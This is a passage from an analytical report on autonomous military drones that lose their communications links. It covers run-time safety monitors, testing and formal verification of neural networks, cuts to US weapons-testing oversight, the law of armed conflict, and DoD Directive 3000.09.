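- The Mobility Forum's *SOFTWARE SAVES LIVES* (2022) gives 11 F-16s, plus three incidents with F-22s. The Air Force's safety centre considers all three to be saves, while Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the software, considers only one of them definite.
- Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with 12 F-16s and 13 pilots.

The system had an easier problem than a drone behind enemy lines, because the ground doesn't move, maps of it are good, and climbing is nearly always safe. The system's designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. Pilots can override the system or switch it off. Because false alarms would have made them do so, it waits until an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

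### When the monitor has the wrong position

Auto GCAS relies on GPS as well as its terrain map, according to AFRL. Hobbs and colleagues list a requirement that it must not act if a system supporting it has failed, because a recovery based on bad data could fly the aircraft into the ground. This is sensible with a pilot on board, but if loss of GPS counts as such a failure, an unmanned aircraft would lose the protection just when it needs it.

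Leaving the monitor on with a wrong position is no better. Suppose the ground vehicle in the braking example is 10 metres closer to the wall than its software calculates. The monitor applies the brakes when the computed distance is 40 metres, but the real distance is 30, so the vehicle hits the wall at 10 m/s. An aircraft can likewise cross a geofence while its computed position stays inside.

Errors in perception have the same effect. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025), a network uses camera images to keep a simulated aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. With one badly tuned controller, the computed path followed the centreline while the aircraft drifted off it. The researchers could prove safety from the chosen starting point if they assumed that the network's errors stayed within a bound that covered up to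 99.68% of them. At one image a second, an error outside that bound would occur about every five minutes on average.

One remedy is to make the monitor allow for every state the vehicle might be in. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) replaces a single estimate of the state with a set that contains the true state with a chosen probability, and permits an action only if it is allowed for every state in the set. That probability can be wrong when conditions differ from those in the data used to build the sets (distribution shift). Large uncertainty can also rule out every action. If an aircraft might be at either edge of a narrow corridor, the monitor forbids turning left or right, and it also forbids flying straight if the corridor bends.

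Zongo and Wei compared two ways of using a worst-case estimate in their drone simulation. Both start by moving the computed positions of two drones closer together, by as much as the assumed error allows. In the first method, a monitor then overrides the policy's action if the drones would get too close too fast. This made almost no difference to safety. In the second, the policy chooses its action using the worst-case positions. The table shows results for the second method with an assumed error of 42 metres.

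| Largest position error in each direction | Near-collisions per run, policy alone | Near-collisions per run, corrected inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 15 m | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 30 m | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 45 m | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 60 m | 0.67 | 0.08 |

Over all the error levels Zongo and Wei tested, near-collisions fell by 90%. They think the overrides failed because the monitor looked only one second ahead and interrupted manoeuvres that the policy had learned to carry out over many seconds. Each figure comes from 100 runs, so 0.01 represents one near-collision, and the increase at zero error is from two near-collisions to eight.

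A serious drawback of correcting the inputs is that nothing checks the policy's output. Zongo and Wei acknowledge that their method, though it performed better, cannot offer the formal guarantee that overriding actions can. Correcting the inputs also requires a good bound on the error. When they assumed a bound of only 6 metres, near-collisions remained frequent once the real error reached 15 metres. A protection level could supply such a bound, if the system can calculate one that is valid and small enough. The drones also learned one another's positions by radio, which jamming might prevent.

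A more capable monitor could combine uncertain evidence from several sensors, but it would lack the simplicity that makes a basic monitor trustworthy. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) warns that such a monitor may itself need machine learning, which could make it at least as hard to assure as the function it supervises.

### Backups over hostile territory

Run-time assurance assumes that a safe backup exists. Over hostile territory, each of the usual lost-link behaviours may put somebody at risk:

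- An aircraft that circles is easier to shoot down, and it eventually runs out of fuel and falls.
- Landing may injure people below or hand the aircraft and its software to the opponent.
- An aircraft that returns without a working radio may look like an attacker to its own side's air defences, or lead an opponent to its launch site.
- Continuing means acting on instructions that nobody can now withdraw.

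If engineers write all these risks as hard limits, the set of safe states may be empty, leaving the monitor with nothing to switch to. They then have to rank the limits, as the designers of Auto GCAS did. But Auto GCAS protects the pilot and the aircraft together, whereas a drone's backup may protect the aircraft at the expense of people on the ground, or people at the expense of the aircraft. Someone has to choose the ranking before take-off, without knowing where the link will fail.

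### Instructions that go out of date

An operator's decision also loses value with time. A vehicle that was alone on a road may have civilians around it an hour later, or a ceasefire may have begun. If the chance of a material change is q per hour and the hours are independent, the probability that a decision still fits after t hours is

P(still fits) = (1 − q)ᵗ

If q is 5%, the probability that a decision made four hours ago still fits is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. The figures below are illustrative and not based on a measured rate.

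| Time since the decision | 1% chance of change per hour | 5% per hour | 20% per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 99% | 95% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 96% | 81% | 41% |
| 8 hours | 92% | 66% | 17% |

Which column applies depends on what the decision was about. A bridge will probably be in the same place tomorrow, but a lorry may be gone in minutes. Changes also tend to cluster, for example when fighting reaches a town, so a constant rate can overstate change on a quiet day and greatly understate it when fighting arrives.

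Onboard sensors can detect some changes, such as a lorry having left its parking space, but they cannot detect that a commander has cancelled the order. An operator could give the order an expiry time. If the order has a 5% chance of becoming invalid each hour, it would have to expire after about two hours to keep the probability that it is still valid above 90%. The aircraft would then need something else to do, and the available backups are imperfect.

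### Drones that continue after losing their link in Ukraine

In Ukraine, jamming routinely cuts drones off from their operators. *Without GPS and constant communication*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, describes drones that an operator guides towards an area and that can continue on their own if the link fails. Onboard software compares camera images with stored examples of equipment or with a map.

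The claimed benefit is that jamming a drone's communications link no longer stops it. Iryna Terekh, chief executive of the Ukrainian manufacturer Fire Point, says the company's system can recognise a target and complete its approach after losing communication for a long time. But she also says that map comparison has not changed the use of drones very much, and that for now the company is mainly collecting better data. Another expert in the UNN report says AI is used in nearly every published video of long-range Ukrainian strikes on Russian supply vehicles. Armed forces have little reason to publish their misses, so a success rate cannot be calculated from these videos, and the report does not give one.

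The report also quotes the claim that electronic warfare cannot, in a sense, confuse a drone equipped with AI. This may be true of jamming the operator's link, but decoys, smoke and darkness can still make the camera unreliable. The experts say Russia is developing similar drones. Neither side's claims are easy to check.

The experts give practical reasons for keeping an operator. Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst, explains that the software matches images without understanding the situation as a person would. Another warning is that an error during a 200-kilometre flight without an operator could make the drone a threat to friendly forces or civilians. At 40 m/s, that flight takes about 83 minutes, and a drone with 1% drift and no map fixes would end up about 2 kilometres off course. Terekh believes a human should make the final decision.

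Kendall argued almost the opposite at a defence forum in December 2023. He said people can supervise AI in combat but will lose if they try to intervene, because a pilot needs a few tenths of a second to react and software needs far less. DefenseScoop reports that he was talking about air combat, where that delay can decide the outcome. On a flight of more than an hour towards a fixed target, an operator's check would cause little delay, but the operator cannot make it without a communications link.

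## Testing and verification before fielding

Nobody can correct an aircraft's software once the aircraft is out of contact, so engineers need evidence before take-off that the software works. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification is right. For example, a specification might require a drone to fly home after 30 seconds without a link. Testers can verify this by switching off the radio and watching what the drone does. To validate the requirement, they have to decide whether the drone should fly home when its own side may shoot at it.

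### Specifying a military vehicle

Engineers cannot write the requirement "recognise a military vehicle" as a formula, the way they can with a stopping distance. Officers could decide whether the specification should count a pickup truck with a machine gun, a burnt-out tank, or a shape under netting with one visible track. Engineers would still have to state which arrangements of pixels show such a vehicle, in any light and from any angle. They use a neural network because they cannot write that rule themselves.

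In practice, labelled images take the place of the specification. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), acknowledges that requirements may not fully describe how a learned system behaves, and that its behaviour cannot be separated from its training data. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists incomplete, subjective and untestable requirements among the main difficulties. Verification then shows only that the network gives the expected labels on the collected images. If nobody collected images of vehicles in snow, the network is neither trained nor tested on them.

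The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, divides the data into four sets to limit this problem.

| Data set | Who has it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers | Setting the network's weights |
| Validation | Developers | Checking progress and tuning the training |
| Test | Developers and testers | Assessing the finished network |
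| Independent test | Testers only | Judging performance in realistic and unfamiliar conditions |

"Validation" in this table is machine-learning jargon and does not mean checking a specification.

The independent test set becomes less useful with repeated use. If testers report that a network missed most vehicles photographed at dusk, its developers will add dusk images to the training data. The next score on the same set will then overstate how well the network performs in conditions its developers did not anticipate. The manual therefore calls for the set to grow over time.

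### What a failure-free record shows

If a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. The same rule applies to hours of flight if failures occur at a constant rate.

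Boeing Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, a jet-powered drone meant to fly alongside crewed aircraft, shows how slowly this evidence builds up. By mid-2025 it had made 130 test flights lasting 150 hours in total, and Boeing had tested it for over 20,000 hours in simulation, according to EX2's *Boeing, RAAF prove Ghost Bat operational effectiveness* (2025). Even with no failures in those 150 hours, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 3/150, or one per 50 flight hours. With one failure, it would rise to about one per 32. These bounds are not estimates of the MQ-28's reliability. The published reports give no failure count, and the aircraft could be far more reliable than 150 hours can prove.

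To demonstrate a rate below one failure per 100,000 hours, testers would need to run the system for 300,000 hours without a failure. One aircraft flying day and night would take 34 years to log those hours.

The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. The MQ-28's 2025 demonstrations included sharing data between aircraft and working with a crewed radar plane, so data links were operating for at least part of the time. If ten of the 150 hours had been without satellite navigation or a link, having no failures in those ten hours would still be consistent with a failure rate of one every 3.3 hours in denied conditions. Repeated sorties over the same range in the same weather provide even less evidence, because they are not independent.

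### Simulation and the choice of scenarios

Taken at face value, 20,000 failure-free simulated hours would lower the bound to one failure per 6,700 hours. But the total failure rate has two components:

total rate = rate of failures the simulator can reproduce + rate of failures it cannot

Simulated hours reduce uncertainty only about failures that the simulator can reproduce. If the simulator doesn't model dust building up on a lens, a million simulated hours will contain no failures caused by dust. Only the 150 real hours provide evidence about failures the simulator omits, so the bound on their rate stays at one per 50 hours.

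Engineers can check a simulator by recreating real flights in it and comparing the results. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) wrote in its fiscal year 2024 report that digital models must go together with live data collection. The 2024 manual requires formal accreditation of simulations, with a focus on how faithfully they represent the system and its environment. But engineers can make these comparisons only for conditions in which real flights have taken place, so confidence in a simulated jamming attack or snowstorm rests partly on extrapolation.

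Simulation is still the only practical way to try large numbers of situations. Eight conditions, such as light, wind and altitude, with five settings each can combine in 390,625 ways. At ten minutes a run, trying them all would take about 65,000 hours, more than three times the MQ-28's total in simulation. Combinatorial testing, one of the techniques in the manual, systematically selects runs so that a few dozen can include every pair of settings at least once. Those runs may still miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions coincide, such as low light, snow and a steep viewing angle.

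Testers can also search deliberately for failures. Valentin and colleagues describe methods that treat the system as a black box and use sample flights to find failures efficiently and estimate their probability. Such methods were an important part of the safety case for ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Failures found in this way need weighting by how common the conditions are:

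P(failure) = Σ P(condition) · P(failure | condition)

Suppose testers searching for failures find that a drone fails in 20% of runs with a low sun and a strong crosswind, and that this combination occurs on 1 flight in 1,000. The combination would then account for 1 failure in every 5,000 flights. Fifty runs under those conditions would produce about ten failures to study, while random sampling would take about 5,000 runs to produce one.

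Weather records can show how often crosswinds occur, but an opponent's choices have no stable frequency. If a drone fails in 20% of runs with a certain kind of smoke, and an opponent learns to produce that smoke on half of all flights, failures in that smoke rise to 10% of all flights. Testers should therefore report the failure rate for each condition separately, since an average across conditions depends on assumptions about what the opponent will do.

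### Why retraining reopens the question

Retraining can change every weight in a network, so earlier test results may not apply to the retrained version. Engineers also cannot retest only one part of the network, as they often can with ordinary software, because what it has learned is spread across its weights.

The 2024 manual warns that training several times on the same data can produce different models. It also tells testers to consider the effects of compressing a model or converting it for another computer, which developers often do to fit a network onto a drone. If five successive versions of the software had each flown 30 hours without failure, for a total of 150, the bound based on the latest version's flights alone would be one failure per 10 hours. Counting only those flights is probably too strict when the versions are similar, but how much of the older evidence still applies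 is a matter of judgement.

A retrained network can score higher overall than the old one and still be more dangerous. Suppose the old network labels 9,500 of 10,000 test images correctly and the retrained one labels 9,600 correctly. The retrained network may have corrected 300 mistakes and introduced 200. Most of those 200 could be ambulances that it now labels as military trucks. Testers can catch this only by comparing the two versions on each type of object.

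The manual requires programme managers to set criteria that trigger new testing after a system enters service, and testers to support ways to return the system to an earlier version. But soldiers may want a retrained detector within days of meeting a new decoy, which leaves no time to repeat months of test flights.

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a network trains on labelled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning until test procedures mature. This is a significant gap because reinforcement learning produced the simulated dogfighting software and the drone-separation policy described earlier. The manual provides a detailed official procedure for testing a detector, but not yet one for testing a learned policy that decides where to fly.

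### What formal verification proves

Testing samples individual inputs. Formal verification uses mathematics to cover every input in a defined set, including inputs that nobody has tried. For an image classifier, a typical query is whether

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

Here x is one particular image, f(x) is the label the network gives it, and ε is the largest change allowed in any pixel value.

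Many tools answer such queries by calculating the range of values that each part of the network can produce. Take a tiny network with one input x between −1 and 1:

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Each term lies between 0 and 1, so adding the ranges gives y ≤ 2. That bound is too loose to prove that y stays below 1.5, so the tool splits the input range at zero. The second term is zero for positive x and the first is zero for negative x, so y ≤ 1 in both halves, which completes the proof. A large network may need so many splits that the tool runs out of time, so a query ends in a proof, a counterexample or a timeout.

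An annual competition measures the progress of these tools. The table gives selected results for the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

| Network | Input values | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
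| Aircraft taxiing, with an image generator | 4 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Indoor object recognition from a moving camera | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Reduced YOLO object detector | 8,112 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Collins Aerospace network | 1.2 million | 0 | 6 | 0 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network, VGG-16, has 138 million weights, and the winner proved all 18 queries about it. The vision transformers (networks that compute how different parts of an image relate) have fewer than 80,000 weights, yet 77 of 200 queries about them remained unsolved. The set-up explains part of the difference. Each transformer query had a limit of 100 seconds, compared with an average of 20 minutes for VGG-16, and the organisers of the transformer test had removed the easy cases.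 Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, but it was penalised for ten incorrect or unsupported answers in other tests, and the transformer test is not designed to expose false proofs.

The object detector is closer to what a drone needs, but it is a simplified version that takes images only 52 pixels square. The Collins Aerospace network takes as many input values as a colour image 640 pixels square, a common size for drone detectors. Several tools found counterexamples to all six queries about it. These are useful to its developers, but they do not show that the tools can prove that a property holds for a network with that many inputs.

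Formal verification is most convincing when a network's inputs have a physical meaning. The ACAS Xu networks advise an aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision, and their five inputs describe the state of the aircraft. Engineers can therefore set a requirement for a range of flight conditions and prove that a network meets it throughout that range. Some of these checks originally took days or never finished. The neural network verification competition allows less than two minutes for each, and three tools solved all 186.

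Proofs for image inputs cover only very small changes in the camera's view. In the indoor recognition test, typical limits were a camera movement of 10 micrometres or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. A drone flying at 30 m/s covers 10 micrometres in a third of a microsecond. The taxiing benchmark avoids this limit by adding a second neural network that generates a camera image from the aircraft's position and heading. A proof can then cover a range of positions, but only for generated images, so its relevance to the real aircraft depends on how closely those images match what the camera would capture.

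Training a network so that its answers are easier to prove correct can make it less accurate. On a standard set of tiny photographs, one network trained this way classified 83.5% of the images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, its answer was proven to stay correct if each pixel value changed by up to 2 parts in 255. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 parts in 255, these figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

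A proof can succeed even if the network labels an ambulance as a tank, as long as it does so under every permitted change. The proof also applies only to an image that engineers chose beforehand, but a drone in flight photographs scenes that nobody has analysed. Snow, a different viewing angle or a printed pattern can change an image by far more than ε. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results.

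The tools can be wrong. The winner gave one incorrect answer in the regular competition, while the runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none. Vibecheck's developers wrote it over two months with an AI coding assistant. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that other software can check.

### Assurance cases and civil standards

No single method covers the whole aircraft, so engineers combine the evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that links a safety claim to the evidence for it. The claim might be that an aircraft flying without signals leaves its permitted area on fewer than 1 flight in 1,000. Engineers could divide this into claims about drift, false map fixes and the run-time monitor. If each causes a violation on fewer than 1 flight in 3,000, and nothing else can cause one, the overall rate is below 1 in 1,000 even if the faults are related.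 Demonstrating each figure by test flights alone would take about 9,000 flights without a failure.

An assurance case is useful partly because it exposes such demands. A reviewer can see that the claim about map fixes rests on five summer flights, or that the argument depends on nobody having altered the map. But an assurance case cannot reveal a hazard that its writers never considered. They also usually want the system approved, so independent reviewers have to look for what is missing. The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook recommends assurance cases alongside simulation, adversarial testing and formal verification.

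Civil aviation is still working out what evidence to require. Under conventional standards, developers trace software back to written requirements, but this does not work for millions of learned weights. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on research from 2021 to 2024, describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

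A joint committee of two standards bodies, US-based SAE International and Europe's EUROCAE, has worked on the problem since 2019. Its planned standard, numbered ED-324 by EUROCAE and ARP6983 by SAE, covers the development and approval of aircraft systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes it as the first international standard of its kind. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026, but the committee's page at EUROCAE now lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

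EASA's rules are at a similar stage. In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reported that a second proposal in 2026 would fit these specifications into the rules for each area of aviation. In June 2026 EASA published a proposed third issue of its technical guidance. The second issue, from 2024, covered AI that assists people or works with them under supervision. An aircraft that acts with little or no human intervention in real time falls into EASA's highest category, advanced automation.

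These standards are for civil aviation, but military buyers could use them to judge a supplier's evidence. Buyers would still need tests for jamming, deception and attack, which civil certification does not cover in the same way.

### How the United States tests military systems

The Pentagon distinguishes developmental testing, which helps engineers find and correct faults during design, from operational testing, which examines whether a system works for its users in realistic conditions. Each armed service has its own testers. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) sets policy for operational testing and independently oversees major programmes.

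The written procedures for testing AI are demanding. The 2024 manual gives testers access to training data and model specifications, and requires tests with poisoned data and attempts to deceive the model. It also calls for evaluating the network as part of the complete system, because even a good detector misplaces objects when given a wrong position.

Less than six months after the manual took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to DOT&E, the office responsible for it. Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that the office had 82 civilian and 12 military staff before the order, which limited it to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. The department expected to save more than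 $300 million a year.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. The remaining staff had more programmes to cover, some in areas they did not know well. A work stoppage on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives further figures from the audit:

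| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 ordered in May 2025; 45 positions by September 2025 |
| Programmes under oversight | 265 in fiscal 2024 | 173 in fiscal 2025 |

Some of the 92 programmes lost oversight for reasons other than the cuts. They had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, or DOT&E had decided that they no longer needed oversight. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route for delivering new equipment, and its staff feared that the armed services could use such routes to avoid tests required by law.

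Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) also reports that the office lost expertise in fields including electronic warfare, which covers jamming and spoofing. A tester without that background may accept a demonstration in which someone only switched off the GPS receiver, although a jammer can make signals intermittent and a spoofer can supply false ones. GAO found a risk of undocumented shortfalls but did not identify a fielded weapon with a defect that the smaller office had missed.

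*Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Military Times, August 2026) reported that DOT&E had removed its annual reports, including old ones, from public view. A defence official explained that foreign opponents could use AI to build a detailed picture of US weaknesses from them. The concern is plausible, since a list of conditions in which a detector fails would help an opponent. But removing old reports cannot recall existing copies, and a law requires DOT&E to publish its reports online. A letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) called the staff cuts reckless and said that the department had provided no analysis to justify them.

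### Fielding early and learning in use

Hegseth has defended a faster approach in general terms: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." On this view, delaying a weapon also leads to deaths, because troops have to fight without it. The argument is especially strong for machine learning, because real operations supply images and tactics that no test range can reproduce, and an opponent may have changed its methods by the time a long test programme ends. A large fleet also provides experience quickly, since a thousand drones each flying one hour a day would log 300,000 hours in 300 days.

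Systems can be used early and still be tested well. In December 2025, GAO found that the Pentagon's test system mostly reacted to problems and could help deliver weapons faster. GAO made 13 recommendations, including involving testers earlier, testing in repeated cycles and collecting feedback from users throughout. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven and partly with five.

Learning from drones in use depends on finding out what went wrong, which is hardest when they have no data link. Suppose 1,000 drones fly into a denied area and 50 do not return. Opponents shot down 40, and software errors caused the other ten losses. The developers receive 950 recordings without a fatal error. If they apply the 3/n rule to these, they get an upper bound of 0.32% on the rate of fatal software failure, although the true rate is 1%. The bound is too low because the missing flights are not a random sample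 and include every fatal software failure.

Errors can also go undiscovered when a drone returns. Its recording may show that the detector labelled a vehicle as a military truck, but often nobody can go to the site to check whether the label was right. If developers retrain the network on its own unchecked labels, they may teach it to repeat its mistakes.

Developers can reduce these problems by recording flight data on board, recovering wreckage where possible and practising over friendly territory with the link switched off but a separate tracking system running. They can also count every unexplained loss as a possible software failure. In the example, that would give a failure rate of 5%, five times the true rate, but the count would include the ten real failures. A rare fault may still destroy several aircraft before anyone can distinguish it from enemy fire.

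## Responsibility and human judgement without a link

The law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any others. The people who plan, order and carry out attacks are responsible for complying with it. This is harder when an aircraft has no communications link, because nobody can change or stop an attack once contact has ended.

### Duties in an attack

*Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) summarises three duties that apply whenever armed forces attack. Distinction means telling civilians from combatants and aiming only at military targets. Proportionality rules out attacks if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precaution means taking feasible steps to protect civilians.

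Proportionality is especially hard to automate because it requires weighing expected harm to civilians against military advantage, and the two have no common measure. A detector might count the people near a truck, but the military advantage of destroying the truck depends on the commander's plans. Destroying an ammunition truck may matter a great deal on the morning of an offensive and very little a day later.

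The duty of precaution continues after launch. Article 57 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. A pilot who sees a school bus can break off the attack. If an unmanned aircraft has no link, only its software can do so, and only if its sensors and rules cover that case.

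Article 36 of the same treaty requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the treaty but reviews weapons under its own rules. Lawyers reviewing a rifle can assume it will behave much the same everywhere, but a learned detector may work over grassland and fail over snow. The lawyers reviewing it therefore need test results for each setting in which forces plan to use it, and retraining can make those results obsolete.

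Reviewers may also have little time. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo under which legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should take no more than ten days, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The ten days begin only when reviewers have the information they need, so the deadline is less severe if testers have already done thorough work.

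### Limits set before launch

If nobody can intervene later, people have to exercise their judgement before launch. They can limit where the system may act, for how long, against what and for which task.

| Limit | Example | Weakness without signals |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Attack only inside a marked area | The aircraft may be outside the area while its computed position is inside |
| Time | Permission to attack ends after 20 minutes | The situation may change sooner |
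| Object | Attack only warships | The detector may mislabel a ship, or an opponent may use decoys |
| Task | Only take photographs once the link is down | The mission may fail |

The time limit is the easiest to enforce. An onboard clock with an error of ten parts in a million is off by less than 0.04 seconds after an hour, as long as the software does not reset it from a spoofed satellite signal.

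A limit on place needs a safety margin at least as large as the bound on position error. If the permitted area is a circle of radius R and the protection level is PL, the share of the area that the aircraft can safely use is

(1 − PL/R)²

A protection level of 1 kilometre leaves 64% of the area of a circle with a 5-kilometre radius, and a protection level of 3 kilometres leaves 16%.

Tight limits also reduce the number of objects that the software can get wrong. If a detector wrongly flags a civilian vehicle with probability f, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among N civilian vehicles is

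1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

If a detector has a 1% chance of a false alarm on each vehicle, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 5% for 5 vehicles, 39% for 50 and 99% for 500. So the same detector may be tolerable for ten minutes over an empty desert road but unacceptable for three hours over a town.

Commanders must also decide what happens if conditions improve. An analysis from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, recommends that a system lose permissions immediately when the evidence supporting them degrades, but regain them only after collecting enough new evidence. This rule is sensible for satellite navigation because a signal that returns after jamming may come from a spoofer.

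### Whether judgement in advance is enough

The argument that advance judgement is enough has four premises:

1. The law requires people to judge an attack, but does not require them to control the weapon until impact. Nobody can recall an artillery shell.
2. Before launch, a commander can learn enough about the target and its surroundings to make that judgement.
3. Limits on place, time, object and task keep the weapon within the situation that the commander judged.
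4. The weapon obeys those limits, and stops if it cannot.

If all four are true, the weapon carries out the commander's decision after a delay, and the commander answers for the result as they would for a missile strike.

The opposing argument begins with the moment of impact:

1. Whether an attack is lawful depends on the facts at the time and place of the strike.
2. Those facts can change after launch in ways that the weapon's sensors cannot detect, such as a ceasefire.
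3. The person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where.
4. That person has therefore not judged the particular attack, and without a link nobody can cancel it.

Both sides can accept that artillery is lawful. A shell usually lands within a minute or two, close to a point that somebody chose, so its crew has judged nearly everything that matters. They disagree about how far this reasoning applies as the area grows and more time passes after the operator's decision. Advance judgement is easiest to defend for a weapon that may attack only warships, for ten minutes, in a stretch of open sea that somebody has just checked. It is much harder to defend for a weapon that may attack any military truck on rural roads for three hours, because the commander can't know who will be near the trucks.

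People are the hardest case because limits on where and when a system may attack cannot separate a soldier who has just surrendered or been wounded from one who is still fighting.

The fourth premise of the first argument is empirical, and there is little public evidence for it, because neither Boeing nor DARPA has published error rates for recognising targets without signals.

Responsibility for a mistake can also be hard to assign. Suppose a drone out of contact strikes an ambulance. The commander relied on a detector that had passed its tests, the testers had used daylight images, and the developer had delivered what the contract required. War crimes generally require intent, or in some legal systems recklessness, so perhaps none of these people committed one. The state remains responsible for what its armed forces do, but it may pay compensation without anyone facing trial. Investigators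 could not count on recovering data from the aircraft, so they would have a better chance of finding carelessness if the unit had recorded before launch who set each limit and on what test evidence.

### Comparison with a jammed weapon

Supporters of autonomy also argue that it can protect civilians. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States argued that automating target identification and engagement could make weapons more accurate. On this argument, a weapon guided by radio or satellite may come down anywhere once jamming cuts off its signal, while one that recognises its target can still hit it.

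Letting jammed weapons choose their own targets could reduce civilian harm in some settings and increase it in others. Suppose jamming leaves 100 weapons without guidance and each falls at a random place nearby. In a town where occupied buildings cover 30% of the ground, about 30 would hit one. If the weapons instead chose their own targets and picked a civilian object 5% of the time, about five would hit civilian objects. Over farmland where buildings cover 1% of the ground, about one unguided weapon would hit a building, while the autonomous weapons would still hit about five civilian objects. These percentages are illustrative, and no public data give the real ones.

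Critics can reply that the comparison leaves out better options. A weapon that loses its signal could disarm itself or fly to an empty area, and a commander who expects jamming could decide not to launch. Commanders with weapons that work despite jamming may also attack in places where they would otherwise have held back, so total harm could rise even if each strike were more accurate. The case for autonomy is strongest when a weapon is already in the air over a populated area and has no safe way to abort.

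### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It covers weapons but excludes unarmed aircraft, and the approval it requires depends on the type of weapon.

| Type | Definition | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator | Required, with few exceptions |
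| Operator-supervised autonomous | Autonomous, but designed so that an operator can step in and stop an engagement | Not required for certain kinds of defence against equipment, such as incoming missiles |
| Semi-autonomous | Intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected | Not required if the weapon has no autonomous mode |

A specific group means something like a particular formation of tanks, not all tanks of a given model. A drone sent to destroy three tanks that an operator has marked is therefore semi-autonomous, while one sent to destroy any tank of that model in a valley is autonomous.

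The same hardware can count as autonomous or semi-autonomous, depending on how it is used. A homing missile that locks on after launch is semi-autonomous if its users' tactics make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in view when its seeker switches on. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions because people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, proposes a broader change that would treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that there is no agreed international definition either.

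Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it is fielded. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the head of research for the first and the head of acquisition for the second. Before development, they check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgement, accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target, and has passed a preliminary legal review.

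A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. This could apply to a retrained detector, but the directive gives no measure of "substantially".

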